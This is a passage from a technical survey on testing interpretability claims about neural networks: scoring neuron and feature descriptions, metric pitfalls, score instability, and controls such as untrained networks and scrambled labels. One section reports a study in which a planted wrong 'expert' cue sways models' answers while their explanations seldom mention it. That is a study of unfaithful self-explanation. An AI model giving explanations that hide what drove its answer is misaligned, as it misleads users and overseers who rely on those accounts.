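Some researchers treat the method as a standard that they don't yet meet. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* calls its own test, which relies on averages, an imperfect measure of faithfulness and concludes that full confidence will require some variant of causal scrubbing. Weight-sparse models are far easier to interpret than ordinary ones, so the standard would probably be even harder to meet for a commercial model.

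Other work addresses the uncertainty in the scores. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, objects that researchers usually report a single figure without an error range, even when they watched the results come in and decided when to stop. For a score between 0 and 1, averaged over *n* randomly chosen tests, the true average lies within

> √(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*)

of the measured one with a probability of at least 1 − δ. An error of at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence therefore takes 738 tests, provided that the tester fixes the number in advance. Someone who checks the results repeatedly needs a wider range, and Asiaee supplies formulas for that case. Loss recovered has no fixed limits, so a tester would have to cap or rescale it before using this formula.

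Asiaee also requires the tester to state how they will choose the interventions, because a different choice tests a different claim. Swapping each variable with probability 0.1 is a mild test of an explanation, while a probability of 0.5 is much more severe. An explanation could pass the mild test and fail the severe one, and a narrow error range around either score wouldn't show which test matters for the claim.

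## Scoring a verbal description by simulation

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation that names several parts and the connections between them. Many claims about language models are just one sentence about a single neuron or feature, such as "fires on years". A neuron or feature fires on a token when its activation there is above zero. Researchers now produce millions of these sentences, mostly by asking other language models to write them.

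A verbal description of a neuron is testable because it lets a reader predict the neuron's activations. Someone who knows only that a neuron fires on years would expect a high activation on "1969" and a low one on "banana". If such predictions match the real activations on new text, the description has passed a test it could have failed. The difficulty of the test depends on the choice of text, and most problems with description scores come from that choice.

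### Predicting activations from a sentence

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated this test at OpenAI. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small with 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, and used GPT-4 both to write the descriptions and to predict activations from them. The procedure for each neuron has four steps:

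1. Run 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and record the neuron's activation on every token.
2. Show GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, with each token's activation beside it, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give GPT-4 the description and some other excerpts, without the activations, and ask it to predict the activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
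4. Calculate the correlation between the predictions and the real activations.

The result is the simulation score, a Pearson correlation over all the tokens in all the test excerpts:

> r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²)

Here aᵢ is the real activation on token i, pᵢ is the predicted one, and a bar marks an average over all tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Doubling every prediction or adding a constant to all of them leaves the score unchanged, so GPT-4's predictions don't have to match the neuron's real scale.

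Suppose a test text has ten tokens, including two years and two other numbers. The neuron's activation is 1 on the years and 0 on everything else. Predictions from "fires on years" match exactly and score 1. Predictions from "fires on numbers" are wrong on the two other numbers and score 0.61. But if the text contains no numbers except the years, both descriptions score 1.

Most neurons rarely fire strongly, so a small random sample of text may contain almost nothing to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored descriptions on a "top-and-random" sample, which combines the highest-activating excerpts with random ones. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give a second reason to include the top excerpts. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so there may be no short description of everything a neuron does, and the top excerpts at least test the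 part that a description might capture.

OpenAI reports that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. Most of these neurons were not very interesting, and the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports an average score of about 0.12 for randomly chosen neurons, using a cheaper model to make the predictions.

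A low score may mean that the description is wrong, that the model making the predictions is weak, or that the neuron has no short description. Bills and colleagues found some support for the last possibility when they searched for directions in the activations that would be easy to describe. In layer 10, these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for ordinary neurons. However, the search adjusted each direction to raise its score, so part of the improvement was guaranteed.

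### Detection and fuzzing

Sparse autoencoders can have millions of features, so asking a large model to predict each feature's activation on every token takes a lot of compute. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) replaces these numerical predictions with yes-or-no questions about whether a feature fires. Most features are inactive on nearly all text, so knowing when a feature fires matters more than knowing how strongly.

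In *detection*, a model is given the description and an excerpt and predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in the excerpt. In *fuzzing*, some of the excerpt's tokens are marked, and the model predicts whether they are the ones on which the feature fires. EleutherAI, the research group that developed both methods, described an early version in 2024. The detection test in that version used 50 excerpts on which the feature fired, with activations ranging from weak to strong, and 20 random excerpts on which it didn't. The fuzzing test used 70 excerpts on which the feature fired, 50 with the right tokens marked and 20 with the wrong ones.

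Both methods are cheaper than simulation because the model outputs one short answer per excerpt and the prompt requires fewer worked examples. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring each feature on 100 excerpts using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Method | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 |
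| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 |

The form of simulation that uses less compute requires the probabilities the scorer assigns to tokens in its prompt, which the companies behind the best closed models don't provide.

Disagreement between fuzzing and detection can be useful, because a description that names the right tokens but omits the context in which they matter can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. When people rated how well 81 descriptions fitted particular texts, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. This is some evidence that fuzzing and detection are no worse than simulation, which takes more compute. However, a description can fit every text it is shown with and still be far too broad.

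EleutherAI also found that the scorers in its early fuzzing test did well on correctly marked excerpts but were very poor at recognising incorrectly marked ones, even though the wrong marks were on randomly chosen tokens.

### Why vague descriptions can score well

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the problem with an imaginary neuron in an image model. The test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the dogs and the cat, so the right description is "pet".

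Three measures compare the pictures a description covers with the pictures that activate the neuron. *Recall* is the share of activating pictures that the description covers. *Precision* is the share of covered pictures that activate the neuron. *Overlap*, or intersection over union, is the number of pictures that meet both conditions divided by the number that meet at least one.

| Description | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
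|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall can't distinguish "pet" from broader descriptions such as "animal" or even "picture", and precision can't distinguish it from narrower ones such as "dog". A common way to check a description is to show people the inputs with the highest activations and ask whether the description fits them. This measures only recall, so a description as vague as "helps track context" would score very well.

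Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests for any scoring metric. Both start from correct labels, which record whether each input contains the described concept.

- The *missing-labels test* deletes each positive label with a probability of one half, which imitates a description that is too narrow.
- The *extra-labels test* adds false positive labels at random until about twice as many inputs have one, which imitates a description that is too broad.

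Either change makes the description worse, so the score should fall. To pass, a metric's score must fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons in each test. This must hold both for real neurons from vision and language models and for simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

Only five of the 18 metrics passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, overlap, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and the area under the precision–recall curve. Recall, balanced accuracy and the area under the ROC curve failed the extra-labels test, so they favour broad descriptions. Precision failed the missing-labels test, and plain accuracy failed both tests.

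Balanced accuracy and AUC barely penalize descriptions that are too broad, because most features fire rarely. Suppose a feature fires on 100 tokens in a million, and a description covers those 100 and 100 others. Its precision is 0.5, its F1 score is 0.67 and its correlation is 0.71. But it classifies 100% of the firing tokens and 99.99% of the silent tokens correctly, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 0.99995, almost the perfect score of 1. Researchers often report detection and fuzzing results as balanced accuracy or AUC.

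Pearson correlation passed only when the test inputs were a uniform random sample. With top-and-random sampling, the method behind the published simulation scores, extra labels lowered the score for only 60% of real neurons. Half of the inputs in such a sample have very high activations, which makes the correlation behave more like recall.

A second experiment gave similar results. Oikarinen and colleagues took neurons whose function is known, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, and measured how reliably each metric ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88 with uniform sampling and 0.66 with top-and-random sampling. They regard passing their two tests as necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be reliable.

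Uniform sampling isn't enough, because a rare feature may not fire in a random sample. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random test set will probably contain neither, so it can't contradict "fires on Socrates" or any other description of the feature. To find errors without reading a huge amount of text, a tester has to look where the description makes a prediction.

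### Testing the best descriptions on new sentences

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the highest-scoring descriptions by Bills and colleagues. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8, and read each description as a claim that the neuron fires on everything the description covers and on nothing else.

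To look for false positives, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that the description covers, put each into a sentence, and checked whether the neuron fired. To look for omissions, they searched a large body of text for tokens on which the neuron fired and asked the language model whether the description covered them. In a manual check, over 95% of the test sentences were valid.

Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50, so the neurons did not fire on about a third of what their descriptions covered, and the descriptions missed half of what made the neurons fire. For example, the neuron described as detecting days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and the one for four-digit years fired on "1959" but not on "2003". The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0.00 when the researchers paired neurons with descriptions at random, so the descriptions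 contain information about the neurons.

Among these neurons, a higher simulation score did not indicate a more accurate description. The correlation between the simulation scores and the F1 scores was −0.1. However, all 300 simulation scores were between 0.8 and 1, and the two measures might agree better over the full range, where most scores are far lower. Huang and colleagues also counted any activation above zero as firing, while GPT-4 wrote the descriptions from the strongest activations, so some of the omissions may be weak responses that the descriptions were not meant to cover.

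Huang and colleagues explain the gap between the two kinds of score with an invented neuron that fires only on "2000", and a description that says "2000 and 2001". Half of what the description covers is wrong. Bills and colleagues used ten excerpts for each score, five with top activations and five random. The top excerpts contain "2000", where the description is right. The error is likely to show only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If a share *n* of all excerpts do, the probability that at least one of five does is

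> 1 − (1 − *n*)⁵ ≈ 5*n*

For *n* = 0.1%, this is about 0.5%. The description would therefore have a good chance of a perfect score, but a test that used the description to choose inputs would include "2001" half the time.

Ambiguous wording also made the descriptions hard to test. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might cover all Italian food or only toppings. Others name a broad category and then a narrow one, such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", so it is unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. Whoever runs the test has to decide what these descriptions cover. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might work better than English for writing explanations.

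They also tested whether the neurons have the causal role their descriptions suggest. If a neuron represents years, then copying its activation from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should change the model's answer from 2024 to 2001. They swapped groups of neurons, ranked by how strongly GPT-4's descriptions linked them to the concept, on tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and the capitals of countries. On most tasks, swapping the top-ranked neurons had no more effect than swapping random ones, and the only exception was a modest effect for numbers. Swapping neurons whose activations correlated with the concept had much larger effects, so the layers do contain the information, but the descriptions did a poor job of identifying which neurons carry it. Swapping a single neuron did not change the model's behaviour in any task they tried.

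Paulo and colleagues report that descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features score better than descriptions of neurons, but recent checks have found similar faults in the feature descriptions. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an informal test in which language models turned descriptions into exact search patterns. About half matched their features almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) examined 200 random features from Gemma 3, an open Google model, and their descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features. For 155 of them, the texts with the highest activations had no clear pattern in common. The stored description was accurate for 23 of the other 45, or 11.5% of the whole sample. That figure comes from one autoencoder at one layer and depends on the inspectors' judgement.

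### Scoring without the description

A description can also get credit for predictions that don't depend on it. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined the fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia stores for features of GPT-2 small. Each test excerpt on which the feature fires is 17 tokens long, and the software cuts it so that the strongest activation falls in the middle. In 91.3% of these excerpts, the strongest activation is exactly on the ninth token.

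Chen tried a rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark. Over 1,001 stored tests of 500 random features, the rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that had read the descriptions averaged 0.838. Neuronpedia does not record which tokens it marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version the site had used. If the wrong marks were in random positions, the rule would score 0.880, and its advantage over the models would no longer be clear. A rule that only counts marks doesn't depend on their positions, and it scored 0.969 because excerpts with wrong marks have more of them, 3.6 on average against 1.9.

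The data files from the simulation tests by Bills and colleagues list the five excerpts with the highest activations first. Chen predicted 1 for every token in those five and 0 for everything else, and got an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. A correlation of this size can therefore come from knowing which excerpts are active, without knowing anything about which tokens the neuron responds to. GPT-4 was not given the order of the excerpts, so it could not have used this method.

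Chen separates these two kinds of success with a formula:

> r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within excerpts, after subtracting each excerpt's average, and r_b is the correlation between the excerpts' averages. The quantity η² is the share of the variation in real activations that lies between excerpts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. The first term measures whether the predictions pick out the right tokens, and the second whether they pick out the right excerpts. Someone who knew only each excerpt's average activation would score η, which was 0.288 for these neurons.

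Chen then built a cleaner test from ordinary web text, with 64-token excerpts cut so that the peak could fall anywhere. The best fixed-position rule scored 0.015. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, averaged 0.331 over 49 features with the real descriptions and 0.013 with descriptions shuffled among the features. Of the 0.331, 0.285 came from picking out the right tokens within excerpts. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 with real descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones. So both models were using the descriptions, which contained real information about when the features fire.

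The harm done by the shortcuts is less clear. When the position of the mark pointed to the wrong answer, the language models still mostly gave the right one, though there were only 16 such cases for each model. Jev ranked the features similarly on Neuronpedia's excerpts and on the cleaner ones, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Chen concludes that the test did not show any harm to the rankings, but warns that it might have missed a partial reordering. The absolute scores are harder to defend. Jev's average fell from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's excerpts to 0.331 on the cleaner ones, although the two sets also differed in length and in the mix of active and silent excerpts.

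A scorer trained on excerpts like Neuronpedia's can learn to predict activations without using the description. Chen trained a small model on these excerpts and their descriptions, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.526 with the actual activations of new features. The same model trained without descriptions reached 0.438, or 83% of that.

### How much scores change between runs

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, asked whether a feature gets the same score when someone repeats the procedure with slightly different choices. They scored features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, by simulation, detection, fuzzing and a fourth measure called purity. They varied the body of text, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the description and the wording of the description. For comparison, they also varied the design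 of the sparse autoencoder, which is what researchers often use these scores to judge.

For every measure and both models, procedural choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the autoencoder's design did. In simulation scores for Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation, and the design accounted for less than 7%.

The table gives their measure of reliability, the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects stable differences between features. They treat values below 0.5 as poor and values of at least 0.75 as good. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when features have no stable differences. The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

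| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Scores can legitimately differ somewhat between bodies of text, since a feature for a programming term may fire on code and never on Wikipedia. But they also differed between two general collections of web text. The ten features with the best simulation or detection scores on one random draw overlapped with the best ten on another about as much as chance would predict, though a new draw should make no difference. Averages over all the features stayed fairly steady, so reporting only averages would hide the problem.

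Fuzzing was the only one of these three scores that changed a lot when the description was reworded. It had agreed best with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' experiment, so a single favourable comparison is not enough reason to rely on one method. The reliability study is also limited, because it used one model for all the scoring, one layer of each network and at most 267 features per condition.

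Repeating a test can show that a score is unreliable, but a reliable score may still be invalid. For example, the rule that checks for a mark on the ninth token would score about the same on every draw.

### A procedure for scoring a description

Suppose a researcher wants to test the claim that a feature "fires on four-digit years". The following steps address the problems above.

1. *Settle what the description covers.* The researcher decides in advance whether "1066", "the year 3000" and "the nineties" count, and removes phrases such as "related to". The researcher also checks that the software keeps the test excerpts separate, since Chen found that one popular program showed the model writing the description 10 of the 50 for each feature.

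2. *Draw test inputs from the description.* A language model can write sentences that contain years from many periods, and the share on which the feature fires gives the precision. In one case in *SAEExplainer* (2026), texts written from the description "web development instructions" produced no activation at all, because the feature responded to terms from a single programming language, Dart. Generated sentences can't reveal what a description leaves out, so the researcher also needs to search ordinary text for tokens on which the feature fires, weakly as well as strongly, and calculate the recall.

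3. *Add hard near-misses.* A random excerpt about cooking is too easy to reject. Better candidates are "2003 people attended", "flight 1984" and "next year". *SAGE* (2025) describes a feature labelled as detecting negative contractions with "n't". It stayed silent on "won't" and "don't" and fired only on "can't". Researchers can also find near-misses automatically. The tests in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) include up to 50 excerpts per feature on which the feature itself is silent but a similar one fires.

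4. *Repeat the test with a shuffled description.* The scorer gets the same excerpts with another feature's description, such as "fires on legal terms". Only the difference between the two scores can count in favour of "four-digit years". (A separate control is needed for untrained networks, whose features can also score well.)

5. *Find the best rule that ignores the description.* Candidates include the position of a token, the number of marks and the order of the excerpts. If one of these rules matches the scorer, the score is no evidence for the description. Chen recommends publishing the best rule's score beside the scorer's.

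6. *Run a separate causal test.* The first five steps can establish when the feature fires, but not what the network does with it.

The F1 score, overlap and the area under the precision–recall curve all passed both of Oikarinen and colleagues' tests. Reporting precision and recall separately also shows whether a description is too broad or too narrow. These scores depend on the share of test excerpts that make the feature fire. If half do, precision will look far better than it would on ordinary text, where very few do. The researcher should therefore report that share and repeat the whole test on several random draws. van der Ben and colleagues advise caution if the intraclass correlation between draws is below 0.5.

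The causal test needs its own prediction, because a correct description of when a feature fires doesn't show how the network uses it. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. Later layers might use its output to start the next word with a capital letter, or to help count sentences.

Bills and colleagues proposed one such test, the ablation score. It replaces a neuron's real activations with the ones GPT-4 predicted from the description:

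> ablation score = 1 − D_simulated / D_mean

D_simulated is the average change in the network's next-token probabilities after this replacement, and D_mean is the change after replacing every activation with the neuron's average. A score of 1 means that the replacement leaves the network's output unchanged, and 0 means that the description does no better than the average. Bills and colleagues found that the simulation score was a reasonable substitute for this measure, which takes more compute, and mostly used the simulation score. But the ablation score still checks only whether the predicted activations are close enough to preserve the network's output, not how the network uses them.

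Paulo and colleagues use intervention scoring to test a description of a feature's effect on the network's output. They strengthen the feature while the network writes text, then measure how much this raises the probability that a model reading the text assigns to the description. One feature in Gemma 2 had no simple pattern in its inputs, but strengthening it made the network produce words about reputation. Across features, fuzzing scores and intervention scores were slightly negatively correlated, so a researcher can't use one to estimate the other.

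For the feature that "fires on four-digit years", the researcher could predict that copying its activation from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" will move the answer towards 2001, and that copying randomly chosen features will not. If copying the feature's activation doesn't change the answer, the description may still be right about when the feature fires, but the researcher has no evidence that the network uses the feature to work out the next year.

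## Choosing a control for each kind of evidence

Shuffling the descriptions shows how well a scorer does with the wrong description. Other kinds of evidence need a similar control, because a high score means little until a researcher knows what score the method gives when the claim is false.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an extreme example from physics. Scientists often replace a complicated system with a few variables, and accept the simpler version if the current values of those variables predict their later values. A version that maps every state of the system to zero does this perfectly, since zero stays zero, but it describes nothing. It passed the test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. A second test, which checked whether the simpler version preserved quantities chosen beforehand, rejected it on all 129.

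A researcher can build a control in four steps:

1. Name an uninteresting cause that could produce the same score.
2. Construct a case in which that cause is present and the claimed one is absent.
3. Run the whole method on that case, including any fitting or searching.
4. Report how far the real score exceeds the control's.

Comparing a result with a random control can change its interpretation considerably. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), researchers changed a small model's activations along one direction to make it give the colour an object has in a picture. A direction trained for this purpose worked 88% of the time, but a random direction worked 58% of the time, so the training added only 30 percentage points. A direction built by hand worked 48% of the time, which was within the 16% to 58% range for random directions of the same size.

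### Untrained networks

An untrained network has the same architecture as the real one but random weights, so nothing a method finds in it can be the result of learning. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used this control on sparse autoencoders. They worked with Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of a model:

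- the trained model
- the model as it was before training began
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept (an embedding is the list of numbers a model starts from for each token)
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every embedding

The last version checks the scoring itself. It gives a word a different embedding each time the word appears, so no description of the text should predict the activations.

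For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 randomly chosen features, and the descriptions were scored with the fuzzing test. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the noise version were near chance. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of trained and random networks about equally well. The gap in description scores between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models, and earlier researchers had found that such scores do separate trained from random single-layer transformers.

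One further measure did separate them. Let pₜ be the share of a feature's activation that falls on token *t* in its strongest examples. The feature's entropy is

> H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that divides its activation evenly among eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose through the layers of the trained models but stayed lower in the random ones. For example, one feature of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model fired on "trainers" whether the word meant tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. The noise version also had high entropy, but its descriptions were poor. Only the trained models had features that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

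Heap and colleagues show that a high average description score is not enough to establish that sparse autoencoders find something extra in trained networks, but they don't claim that the autoencoders find nothing extra.

Another control keeps the trained network and randomises part of the autoencoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze some parts at random values or kept them close to their starting values. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.73 for making targeted changes to the model, compared with 0.72. These scores therefore can't show that an autoencoder has learned the right directions. On artificial data with known features, three of four standard designs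 accounted for 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7–9% of the features.

Researchers can also retrain the autoencoder and see whether a feature comes back. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations from different random starts. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Features that almost never reappeared had little effect on the network's predictions, and their descriptions were more often about word fragments. As a group, however, these features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they weren't pure noise.

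### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found spots in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional content of the photographs. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

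Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has a similar problem that is harder to fix. They cite studies in which probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction all gave plausible explanations of random networks. Correcting for multiple tests was enough to fix the salmon result, but the data from a neural network often fit several incompatible explanations, which statisticians call non-identifiability. For example, either of two parallel circuits can be faithful on its own, and more data of the same kind won't rule either out.

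Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what forms it may take and how to measure its errors, then report its uncertainty. That uncertainty will be large when several explanations fit equally well.

As a first step, they suggest testing a result against random networks:

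> p = (1 + *b*) / (*B* + 1)

*B* is the number of random networks, and *b* is the number on which the method scores at least as well as it does on the real one. One test used probes on BERT, an older language model, and 20 random copies of it. When the probes predicted whether a film review was positive, they beat guessing by a wide margin on every layer of the trained model, but on no layer did they do significantly better than on the random copies, so that result fails the control. When they predicted parts of speech, they did significantly better on the trained model's middle layers than on the random copies. In a test on Pythia-160M, probes for the latitude and longitude of named places also did significantly better on the final layers than on random networks.

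Twenty random networks are too few for a strict test. The smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer passes at the 5% level only if it beats all 20. A researcher who tests 12 layers and applies the simplest correction for multiple tests needs at least 239 random networks before any layer can pass. Even then, Méloux and colleagues consider beating a random network a very low bar.

### What random networks preserve

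Random weights don't remove all the structure in a network's activations, and some of what remains comes from the text. Heap and colleagues raise this objection to their own control. Suppose that an input *x* mixes a few active items from a long list *z*, so that *x* = *Dz* plus some noise. Multiplying it by a random matrix *W* gives

> *Wx* = (*WD*)*z* + *W*(noise)

This is still a mixture of the same few items, so a sparse autoencoder may be able to recover them. In small experiments, random networks sometimes even made their inputs look sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open how much of their main result each effect explains.

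Research on image models supports the objection. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that much of the input to an ordinary random network can be recovered from its activations. According to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), randomising a network's upper layers changes some activation statistics only mildly, so even a good method should give partly similar explanations before and after.

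When trained and random networks get equal scores, the descriptions may therefore be true of both. For example, "fires on the word 'trainers'" was accurate for the untrained Pythia model. The equal scores count against the further claim that training produced the feature. The random network should suit the claim being tested. To test whether a model's later layers add anything to its embeddings, for instance, a researcher should keep the trained embeddings and randomise the rest, as Méloux and colleagues did for the place names.

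The objection is weaker when the claim is about a task the network learned to do. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), researchers asked Claude to read the weights of small networks, some of them untrained. The prompt always allowed the answer that the weights were random. If Claude confidently named a task for an untrained network, it was relying on prior expectations.

### A planted cue

Causal claims need more specific controls. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Arshia Eftekharizadeh studied whether a language model that explains its answer reuses the information that caused the answer or makes up a plausible story afterwards.

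To be sure what caused the models' answers, Eftekharizadeh added a cue to each multiple-choice question. The cue was the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always a wrong option. Over 2,116 questions, it raised the rate of answering X by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. Depending on the model, only 0.4% to 6.4% of the explanations mentioned the cue. These low rates are not conclusive, because a model could use the cue while writing an explanation without mentioning it.

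Eftekharizadeh then tried three kinds of internal evidence. The first was attribution, which tests whether a few parts of the network carry most of the cue's effect. Some parts matter for producing almost any fluent text, so the control was a random set of parts of the same kind from the same layers. In an earlier trial with a different cue, 24 of 476 parts carried 91% of the effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as random sets did. When the model was explaining its answer, the ratio was 1.85, below the required 2.0.

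For the second kind of evidence, Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the computation that produced the answer into the one that produced the explanation. On a scale where 1 is the change from naming a different option in the cue, the copied activations moved the start of the explanation by 0.194. Activations from a run whose cue named another option moved it almost as much, by 0.189. Part of the problem was that the copied activations did not line up with the right tokens. After Eftekharizadeh corrected this, the difference between the two sources was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022, so there was no sign that the content of the cue mattered.

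### The scrambled-label control

For the third kind, Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the activations that represents which option the cue named. The method treats the activation on question *i* with cue *c* as a sum:

> h_ic = α_i + β_c + noise

Here α_i depends on the question and β_c on the option named. Running the same question with two cues and subtracting the activations removes α_i and leaves the difference between the two options. Averaging these differences over many questions gives a direction for each pair of options. In Llama-3.2-3B, these directions predicted the differences on new questions with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be perfect.

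Eftekharizadeh then erased the part of each activation along the direction. The largest effect was in Llama-3.2-3B, where the start of the explanation moved by 0.0028, or 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue. This was clearly more than the effect of a random direction with the typical geometry of the model's activations in all three random draws.

The second control repeated the whole fitting procedure after scrambling the option labels separately for each question. The resulting direction reproduced 61–76% of the effect. The rule set in advance required the upper end of the 95% interval for this share to be below 50%, so the result failed. A researcher who had used only the random direction would have missed the problem.

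Erasing a direction removes the part of the activation that lies along it, so the size of the edit depends on the direction, and the control edits also have to be about as large as the real ones. Edits for the scrambled direction were typically 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as those for the real direction, so size doesn't explain the failure.

The scrambled control may be too strict for some claims. The fit still uses real activation differences, and the high R² shows that nearly all the variation in them comes from the options the cue names. A direction fitted to scrambled labels is therefore probably a mixture of directions for different options. If so, the failure counts against the claim that the explanation uses the contrast between two particular options, but is weaker evidence about whether it uses the cue at all.

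Eftekharizadeh later ran the same tests on a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B. Erasing the direction had no clear effect, but replacing the activation along it with the value from a run with a different cue moved the explanation by 0.00047. The scrambled direction reproduced 16–23% of this shift and the random direction 1–4%, so the result passed.

The pass is hard to interpret because the edits along the real direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled one and twelve times as large as those along the random one. If effects grow in proportion to edit size, equal edits would raise the scrambled direction's share to roughly 40–65%, a range that includes the 50% limit. Changing the cue also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer the model was explaining, so the model may have responded to the disagreement instead of the option. Eftekharizadeh reports both alternative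 explanations alongside the pass.

### Matching the control to the evidence

The first three rows of the table follow Eftekharizadeh's standard, and the last two apply the same reasoning to features.

| Evidence | Uninteresting cause | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few parts carry most of the effect | Those parts matter for almost any text | Other parts from the same layers, of the same kind and general importance |
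| Copied activations change the output | Any foreign activation would change it | Activations from a run where the variable has another value, and from a neutral run of the same length |
| A direction predicts the variable, and editing along it changes the output | The fitting method finds influential directions whatever the labels | A direction fitted to scrambled labels, with edits of similar size |
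| Descriptions of features score well | Random weights preserve simple patterns in the text | The same procedure on an untrained network |
| The best of many features matches a concept | A large search finds some match by luck | The best feature from the same search with scrambled labels |

Scrambling labels can also expose a flaw in the test. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) used examples of a model's successes and failures to find a direction meant to correct its judgements about whether one sentence follows from another. A direction computed from shuffled success and failure labels achieved a nominal 100% correction. It had changed every "entailment" answer to "contradiction", which counted as success because the model's successes were exactly the cases where it answered "contradiction".

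### Why a failed control means "not established"

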